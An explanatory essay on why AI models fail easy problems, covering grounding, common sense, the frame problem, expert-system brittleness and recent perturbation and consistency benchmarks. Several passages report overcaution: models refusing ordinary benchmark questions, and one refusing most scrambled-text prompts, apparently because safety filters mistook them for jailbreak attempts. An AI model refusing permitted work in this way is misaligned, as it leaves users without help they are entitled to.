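# Why AI reasoning breaks on easy problems: grounding, common sense and the comparison with human reasoning

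## What do brittleness, grounding and common sense mean?

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The main example is the language models behind chatbots. By late 2026, AI could help solve very hard problems but still failed some easy ones. In November, a computer-checked proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. The same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published a set of elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong.

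The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had described a "jagged technological frontier" a year earlier, after running a field experiment with office professionals. Both phrases mean that a system can fail at tasks people would expect to be easier than the ones it can do.

A common explanation for why AI models fail on easy problems is that they have only processed words about the world, so they lack grounding and common sense, and this makes them brittle. All three terms are older than the models, and people use them so loosely that the explanation can sound true whatever the evidence is.

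### How a language model learns

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "she dropped the glass and it", a good model gives "broke" a high probability and "sang" a low one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. A model trained only on text learns about glasses only in this way, but many current models also take in images.

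A model at this stage continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The idea goes back to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks for step-by-step working. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, explains that writing out steps helps because it breaks a task into smaller problems and keeps intermediate results in the text, where later predictions can draw on them. The survey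 adds that the model is still predicting one token after another. The steps can contain mistakes, and they can be a justification made up afterwards, with little relation to how the model reached its answer.

### Two kinds of brittleness

Brittleness means failing on a problem that differs from solved ones only in ways that should not matter, or failing on some attempts at the same problem but not others. The second kind of failure can happen because language models usually give different outputs for the same input, unlike the programs engineers wrote in the 1980s. The software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities.

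The two forms can produce the same score. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a problem, with different names and numbers, and runs each version ten times. One model always solves nine of the versions and never solves the tenth. Another solves every version nine times out of ten. Both score 90%. Asking the first model again will not help with the version it fails. The second model can solve every version, but no single answer from it is reliable. A majority vote over repeated answers would probably correct most of its errors.

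A system's competence is what it can do, and its performance is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in linguistics in the 1960s. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence, for example, has not forgotten the grammar. Kelly and colleagues ask, in almost these terms, whether a language model's wrong answer shows that the model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but uses it inconsistently.

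A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the problem is competence (lacking the ability) or performance (having the ability but failing to apply it), though it is tempting to blame performance when people slip and competence when machines do. Telling the two apart takes more evidence, such as what happens on a second attempt, or when the questioner asks directly for the fact that the problem depends on. If the answer is a small whole number, a model that guesses will eventually hit it, so one success in many attempts is weak evidence of competence. A right answer can also come from a shortcut, a rule that works in most cases but not for the reason that makes the answer correct.

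### Grounding and common sense

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about, through perception, action or some other causal route. A child's word "mug" is tied to objects the child has seen, lifted and dropped. In a model trained on text, whatever corresponds to "mug" is learned from the words that appear near it, such as "coffee", "handle", "steam" and "dishwasher". Philosophers disagree about whether such a model has no connection to mugs or an indirect one, through the people who wrote the text.

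Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that speakers leave unsaid, and the ability to apply it when it matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, included both parts in the abstract of *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), where he described a person thinking with common sense as using general knowledge of the world to decide what to do in a particular situation.

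The lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) explains both halves. Its example of common-sense knowledge is a glass of water on the speaker's podium. Everyone in the room knows that if the glass falls, it will break almost at once, and that nobody sitting ten feet away will get wet. They don't work this out from the equations of fluid flow, for which they have neither the input data nor the time.

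McCarthy illustrates the application of knowledge with the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or a silence, and work out that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. The if-then rules of the time stored a fact only as part of one procedure, so it could be used only for that procedure's purpose. By that standard, a system can contain a piece of knowledge and still lack the common sense to use it in other ways. McCarthy conceded that the line between knowledge and reasoning is not firm, since one programmer can build in as a method of reasoning what another writes down as a fact.

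Grounding and common sense are separate ideas, as McCarthy's work shows. McCarthy planned to give machines common sense by writing facts down in logic, without any perception or physical action. After the lecture, an audience member said that the falling glass seemed to be a matter of experience, and asked whether programs would need twenty years of it too. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of the lecture, records McCarthy's reply. McCarthy called the existing methods of changing programs "education by brain surgery", and said that before a program can learn something, it must have some way of representing the change in its behaviour internally.

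### Earlier attempts to give machines common sense

McCarthy had set this goal a quarter of a century earlier in "Programs with Common Sense", written in 1958 and published in 1959. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. He proposed giving the program facts as sentences of formal logic.

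In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, the frame problem. In one of their examples, Ann has a telephone, Bob is at home, and his number is in the phone book. Ann plans to look up the number, dial it and talk to Bob. To prove that this plan works, a program treats each action as a step from one situation to the next. Dialling works only if Ann still has a telephone after looking up the number. But the program is given only the fact that she had one at the start, and it can't deduce from this that she still has one. It can't rule out that looking up the number made the telephone disappear or sent Bob out of the house.

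So somebody must add a sentence stating that looking up a number does not change who has a telephone, and another stating that it does not move Bob. With n kinds of action and m kinds of fact, there may be as many as n × m such sentences. A small world with 100 kinds of action and 500 kinds of fact could need 50,000, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

A better approach is a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that an action changed them. This is the "common sense law of inertia", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, classical logic cannot express it. The rule has endless exceptions. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, unless it is moved into a pot of paint. A new premise must therefore be able to overturn an earlier conclusion, which classical logic does not allow.

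People often take back conclusions when they learn something new. In McCarthy's example, you plan to ask a friend for a ride, drop the plan when you hear that the friend's car is at the garage, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Logicians, including McCarthy, developed "nonmonotonic" systems to formalise this kind of revision. A language model learns the ordinary defaults from text, so nobody has to write such axioms for it. The remaining difficulty is the pot of paint, the one exception that matters here and that nobody has mentioned.

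Meanwhile engineers were building expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually did not detect their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

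MYCIN had this jagged profile about forty years before current language models did, but the two differ in a way that matters for explaining their failures. Anyone could read MYCIN's rules and confirm that they didn't include the fact that untreated cholera kills quickly, whereas nobody can determine what a language model contains by reading its parameters. McCarthy also thought that not every program needs common sense. Chess programs had none, and MYCIN was useful as long as the physician supplied it.

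Douglas Lenat's Cyc project aimed to supply the missing knowledge by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two limits on large software: its brittleness when it meets problems its builders did not foresee, and the labour needed to build it. They planned to spend the next decade assembling a very large base of facts and rules of thumb about the real world, along with efficient methods for reasoning over it, and hypothesised that this might overcome both limits. A later column in Cognitive World said Cyc held 15 million items, including the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts. The column favours this approach but still describes brittleness as an unsolved problem. This is some evidence against the idea behind Cyc, that brittleness comes from missing knowledge, but the evidence is limited because 15 million items may simply be too few.

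With language models, researchers shifted their emphasis from building common sense to testing for it. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that each contain an ambiguous pronoun. In one, the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, since the two sentences have the same structure. The designers thought that only a system with some knowledge of sizes and containers could get both right.

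By 2019, language models further trained on problems of this kind were scoring above 90%, but few people concluded that machines now had common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues discuss the schemas as a surrogate task, one that stands in for the ability researchers care about. A surrogate is a good test only if nothing other than that ability can produce the right answers. That was doubtful here, because a system trained on an enormous amount of text can exploit regularities of wording that the designers never noticed. Even a schema free of such clues names both candidates and asks directly about the thing to be resolved, whereas in daily life people have to notice for themselves that something like the size of a suitcase matters.

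### The explanation to be tested

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts the now large body of research on these failures along two axes. One axis is the type of reasoning, which is either embodied, meaning it depends on physical interaction with an environment, or non-embodied. The paper further divides non-embodied reasoning into informal and formal.

| Kind of reasoning | What it covers | Example of a failure |
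|---|---|---|
| Non-embodied, informal | Intuitive and social judgement | Earlier information disrupts the recall of a later update |
| Non-embodied, formal | Rule-based work in logic, mathematics and code | After training on "A is B", a model fails to infer "B is A" |
| Embodied | Predicting physical events and acting on them | A plan for a robot includes a physically impossible action |

The other axis is the kind of failure. Fundamental failures come from the models' architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations affect a particular domain in which people expect competence. Robustness failures occur when a model seems to do well on a task but fails when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

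The classification is useful for organizing failures, but it should not be given much weight as a theory. "Robustness" describes a symptom and "fundamental" is a claim about causes, so one failure can be both, and Song and colleagues classify cognitive biases that way. The word "embodied" is more of a problem, because they apply it to text-only questions about the weight or softness of objects, which can be answered without physical interaction. Calling a wrong answer to such a question an embodied failure assumes that having a body would have prevented it.

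Song and colleagues state the grounding explanation most plainly for physical reasoning. They say that people acquire this knowledge effortlessly through experience, while language models rely on text and lack physical grounding. For more general skills, such as suppressing a habitual response, they report that some researchers hold the same view, but they also give competing explanations unrelated to having a body, including the objective of next-token prediction and the way models spread their attention over a long input. Anand and colleagues also list "weak causal grounding", but as a recurring failure rather than a cause. If "grounding" can name both the failure and its cause, the explanation risks being circular.

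The grounding explanation is that models have no contact with the world their words describe, therefore lack common sense, and therefore fail on easy problems that require it. This can be tested. If the knowledge is missing, a model should also get the relevant fact wrong when asked for it directly, and it should fail every time the problem is repeated. A model that gives the fact correctly but doesn't use it in the problem has failed to apply its knowledge, and it is less obvious how a lack of grounding would cause that. If the explanation is right, failures should be concentrated in questions about physical things and everyday situations, and be rarer in tasks such as shuffling letters or following an arbitrary rule. Training on images should reduce the failures, and training on action should reduce them more. People, who have had bodies all their lives, should mostly not make the same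 mistakes.

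## How do models fail on problems they can solve?

Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee-mug question, measures how consistently a model solves the same problem and close variants of it. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, assembled 136 families of elementary prompts. Each family has one original problem and three variants that change the names, order or layout but not the task. They gave each of 18 models all 544 prompts six times, without search or other tools.

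The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires every answer in a family to be right. Among all the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, with 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, scored lowest, with 18.6%.

Someone asking ordinary questions would see fewer mistakes than these error rates suggest, because Kelly and colleagues selected problems that most people can solve and some model had got wrong. They kept an original problem only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. They also kept a family of problems only if at least three of four human raters solved the original. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the collection was complete, so the problems weren't selected for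 those models' mistakes.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a model makes four independent attempts at a problem, with an 80% chance of solving it each time. The chance that at least one attempt is right, called pass@4, is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The chance that all four are right, called pass^4, is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With one attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

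Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how the model is used. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A company that uses a model to read invoices has no checker and needs every answer to be right, so the relevant measure is pass^k. It seems puzzling that models can prove theorems but miscount mugs partly because people are comparing a task where one success in many attempts is enough with a task where every attempt has to succeed.

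Kelly and colleagues estimate both quantities from six attempts. If c of n attempts are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a prompt with five right answers out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. Every pick contains a right answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only five picks avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 1/3.

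Their strictest measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct. If just one of the 24 answers collected for a family is wrong, the family's score falls from 1 to 1/3. If any prompt has three or fewer correct answers out of six, the score is zero.

Any model that made scattered mistakes would score low on a measure this strict. If a model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on every prompt, all 16 answers would be right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The last column of the table applies this calculation to five of the models.

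| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if errors were evenly scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

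All five models do much better than the figures in the last column, so their errors must cluster. The errors could cluster in families, where a model fails all four versions of a problem, or on single prompts, where a model repeatedly fails the same version.

Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster mostly on single prompts rather than within families. The model answers a prompt correctly four times out of four 93.8% of the time. If failing one prompt were unrelated to failing the others in its family, the model would complete 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of families, and it actually completes 80.5%. Clustering on single prompts therefore explains the rise from 49% to 77%, and clustering within families adds only three points. The other leading models show similar results. Across the top 12, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer have errors on exactly one prompt, and the model solves the other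 three on all six tries.

This counts against the idea that the models lack the skill, because eighteen right answers in a row on three versions of a counting problem are not luck. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of ability is rarely why frontier models fail these tasks. However, they rely on a near-perfect score for getting at least one of 16 answers right somewhere in a family, which is a very lenient test. The run of right answers on the sibling prompts is better evidence.

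The failures cluster on particular prompts, so random slips don't explain the pattern either. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of prompts solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and the share solved all four times (pass^4) differ by less than half a point. It fails about 2% of the prompts (roughly eleven) on nearly every attempt and solves nearly all the others every time. Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined.

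Either the variant that 15 models failed is hard for models in general, or something is wrong with it. Kelly and colleagues checked this family by hand and found the answer unambiguous. Across the whole benchmark, a model they used as an auditor judged only 3% of wrong answers to be possibly defensible. However, the human raters saw only the original problems, and nobody has measured how people do on this variant.

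### What the wrong answers were about

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups are mistakes about a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Models repeatedly make mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

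These percentages come from a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, which read one failed response for each model and prompt and assigned a cause. A second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%. The shares also depend on the mix of prompts, 58% of which include an image. It is fairer to compare families with and without images. The nine best models completed 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with images, so they are weaker on images, but by less than a reader might infer from the 73%.

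Weak visual perception fits the grounding explanation better than weak spelling or arithmetic would. The exam provides little evidence about common sense, because only four of its 136 families test everyday physical knowledge, such as the effects of gravity or the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

### Trick questions about everyday situations

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice text questions about space, time and social situations, many with trick wording. A similar question that has been widely shared is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The SimpleBench team reports that Claude Fable scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people with no special training.

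The remaining gap of 1.8 points means little, and so would a model closing it. The human figure comes from nine people, and the *SimpleBench* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says they answered only some of the questions. The test has 213 questions, so the gap amounts to about four of them. Random variation in which questions were chosen alone gives a score near 82% a margin of error of about five points either way.

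The score is also a form of pass@1, averaged over five runs per question, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable fails the same fifth of the questions every time or fails each question about a fifth of the time. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer". That hint, which users don't normally give outside the test, is useful because the difficulty lies in noticing that a realistic detail matters.

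### Changing the numbers

The families in Humanity's First Exam are based on an older method, the perturbation test. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test question, such as new names, new numbers or an added irrelevant sentence. Researchers started using perturbations because models may have seen popular test questions and their answers during training. A model that has memorised an answer will give it for the original question but not for an altered one.

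In 2024, Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published a short problem: Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Many models of the time answered two, and their success rates varied when only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed.

The best-known perturbation test came out the same year. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, worked with GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of them into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. In one problem, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question is the price of a 60-minute call. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. With variables in place of the numbers, a call of L minutes costs

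t × a + (L − t) × b,

where a is the first price, b the second and t the minute at which the price changes. Any sensible choice of values gives a new problem with a known answer. At $0.70 for the first 20 minutes and $0.40 afterwards, for instance, a 50-minute call costs 14 + 12 = $26. Somebody who can solve one version can solve them all, apart from slips in the arithmetic.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets, and tested 25 models. They set nearly all the models to pick the most probable token every time, which removes most of the random variation between runs. Even so, Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. A model that either understood a template or didn't would have scored the same on every set. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

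The table gives results for four of the models. The problems in the column for two extra conditions really are harder. In the phone example, the price drops again after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
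| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in score as support for the view that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for that view, because GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, lost only a tenth of a point on them.

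The statistics are also in dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether a fall was larger than chance would produce by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. But the original score is an estimate from 100 questions, and a score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of more than three points. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their results would not be significant under a test proposed by other researchers that allows for this error.

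In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models. They fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates whether the new versions are harder than the original. The new versions made a statistically significant difference for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect is real for some models. For the other 12, 100 original questions are too few to establish an effect, but this doesn't show that there is none.

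They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the difference unimportant. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds about one to the total. When they accounted for this total, the effect disappeared for four of the eight models.

The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did as well on the new versions as on the originals once it could write a short program to do the calculations, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. Two other models did worse on the new versions only when the worked examples in the prompt used the standard GSM8K wording. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models relied on patterns from the training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested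 of all the models. The re-evaluation covered only openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Adding a sentence that should not matter

Accuracy fell further when problems included irrelevant clauses. Freda Shi and colleagues had already shown in 2023, with a set of altered problems called GSM-IC, that irrelevant context can lower a model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses that seem relevant to the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

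Every model they tested lost accuracy on such questions. Phi-3-mini lost over 65 points, and o1-preview, the most robust, still lost more than 15. The researchers also gave some models eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, each showing the right steps without the extra clause. This made little difference for most of those models.

A later replication suggests that the added clauses lowered accuracy mainly when they weren't truly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, retested the effect with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the added clauses into those that were truly irrelevant and those that a reasonable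 reader might take into account, such as a note that a referee's review had turned three of a basketball player's three-point baskets into two-pointers. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from no change.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative, because GPT-4o was also in the original study. It did badly on the unsorted questions and well on the sorted ones, so progress since 2024 can't explain the difference. Much of the original drop probably came from questions that could reasonably be read in two ways. In conversation, people mention things because they matter, and a reader who assumes the same of a problem will try to use every number in it.

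The post goes too far in treating the whole effect this way. Removing clauses that might mislead a reasonable solver may also remove some that would mislead only a careless one. The selection was also uncertain. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and a second model kept 36%, although the falls were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to defend, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis. Another problem asks what a shopper should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, even though the question states unambiguously that the listed prices are today's.

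### Scrambled text, typos and stray spaces

School arithmetic has become too easy to distinguish the best models, so newer tests alter harder problems or alter the text more severely. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, and changes the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes are mild, such as writing "not not prime" for "prime". Others reverse the letters of every word, interleave two problems character by character, or write the problem into a grid that must be read up and down the columns. The prompt explains how to undo every change except the double negatives, which need no explanation.

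Average accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and by 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Openly available models did far worse. Accuracy fell by 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B, and some models solved nothing when the characters of two problems alternated.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that required it to manipulate symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass the model's restrictions, since attackers do disguise forbidden requests this way. A refusal is as useless to a user as a wrong answer, but it is almost no evidence about reasoning, so it is a mistake to quote the 52% as a collapse in reasoning.

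Scrambling a problem is a harsher test than changing its names, because the model also has to decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. A person would find both tedious to decode. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it exceeded a length limit, so part of the drop may come from models that used up most of that length on decoding.

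A second experiment avoided this difficulty by using unaltered problems. Each prompt contained several unrelated problems, and only the last was scored. The openly available models did worse on a problem when they had solved others before it, while the commercial ones were less affected. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. While some of the open models worked on the last problem, between 10% and 16.5% of their attention still went to the earlier problems and their solutions. This fits the idea that earlier problems and solutions distract the model, but it doesn't establish it, because attention to a passage doesn't necessarily do any harm.

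Much smaller changes can matter too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered widely used tests with the kinds of noise found in real messages: typos, split and merged words, stray spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, irrelevant personal details, and paraphrased questions. In a sample checked by humans and automatic methods, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained all the crucial information.

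For each kind of change, Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop in score that any version of it caused, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to words, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point and GPT-5's by 5.7. Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, lost 21.6 points because of characters such as spaces and quotation marks at the edges of the prompt. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a lead of a point or two on a standard test is weak evidence that one model is better.

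Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a test has two questions, each in ten wordings, and a model gets 50% of the prompts right. If it always solves one question and never solves the other, all the variation lies between questions, and the model is not brittle. If it solves each question in five of the ten wordings, all the variation lies within questions. In the real models they tested, up to half of the variation lay within questions. Because they ran each prompt only once, this share also includes any run-to-run randomness, so they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

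Two choices in the study probably make the commercial models look more fragile than they are in normal use. The researchers report the worst result in each group of changes rather than a typical one. They also asked for only the letter of the answer and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the models had little chance to recover from a garbled word by working through the question.

### Which kinds of brittleness have shrunk

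The clearest improvement is in run-to-run consistency. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 98.0% of prompts at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and 94.9% on all four (pass^4). For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures are 97.9% and 97.5%. The newer model solves the prompts it can solve almost every time, but it fails all four attempts on about the same share of prompts as before. A majority vote over repeated answers would therefore correct almost nothing for OpenAI's best model. Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, pass@4 rose from 89.9% to 95.3% and pass^4 from 80.7% to 91.5%, so the newer model solves more prompts and solves them more consistently.

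Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems already had a negligible effect on GPT-4o in 2024, and most of the evidence that irrelevant clauses generally cause models to fail has not held up. Progress on typos and stray characters is less certain. The latest models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and nobody has shown whether the models of late 2026 still lose several points to them when answering without reasoning.

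Small models still make simple mistakes that large models mostly no longer make. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which is a clear failure of performance rather than ability. These mistakes matter because many products run on small models to save money.

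Models also still refuse unnecessarily, though much less often on ordinary questions than on scrambled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on Humanity's First Exam. Because a single refusal makes a whole family of questions count as failed, this lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Failures in which a model gives the same wrong answer to the same prompt every time have been the hardest to remove. Many involve pictures. In others, which make up about 8% of all wrong answers in the exam, the model accepts a false premise or answers a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, given a well-known riddle with its key condition changed, it gives the solution to the original riddle.

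## Is the common-sense knowledge missing, or present and unused?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question he had put to four chatbots: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out the obvious answer. If the grounding explanation is right, models that fail such questions should lack the fact rather than know it and fail to apply it.

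### Testing 53 models on the car wash question

Four days after the post, Wunderlich reported a large test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and explain why. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right on some of the ten runs, and 33 were never right. The reasons given for walking were much the same, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

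Opper was reporting its own test and has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for adding context to prompts and its post recommends adding context as a remedy. But the company published its full data, and *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found the same thing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33 models that never chose to drive in Opper's test. With the distance set at 100 metres, the model recommended walking in all 20 of Jo's runs.

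Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer isn't accessible to those 33 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that is wrong. Jo added different instructions and background information to the question and ran each combination 20 times:

| Added to the question | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
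| The role, and an instruction to answer in four steps | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, and further background | 20 of 20 |

The four steps are to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. They come from advice for job interviews and don't mention cars. With the role and the four steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This is one model and one question, but it shows that a model can fail a question ten times out of ten and still have everything it needs to answer it.

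A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In the single-run test, two Perplexity models correctly answered "drive", but their reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When Opper repeated the question, one of them gave the same reason ten times but answered "walk" each time.

### Pairing each question with a twin

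A model that answers "drive" to every walk-or-drive question will pass the car wash test without taking the constraint into account. To detect this, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a twin in which the constraint no longer applies. In the twin of the car wash question, the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can stay at home and the car wash is close, so the better answer is to walk.

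Two probabilities describe how a model responds to such a pair. The first, p_A, is the probability that it picks the constrained answer (here, "drive") when the constraint is active. The second, p_R, is the probability that it picks the same answer when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always responds correctly has S = 1. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two versions, ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)], which simplifies to (1 + S)/2.

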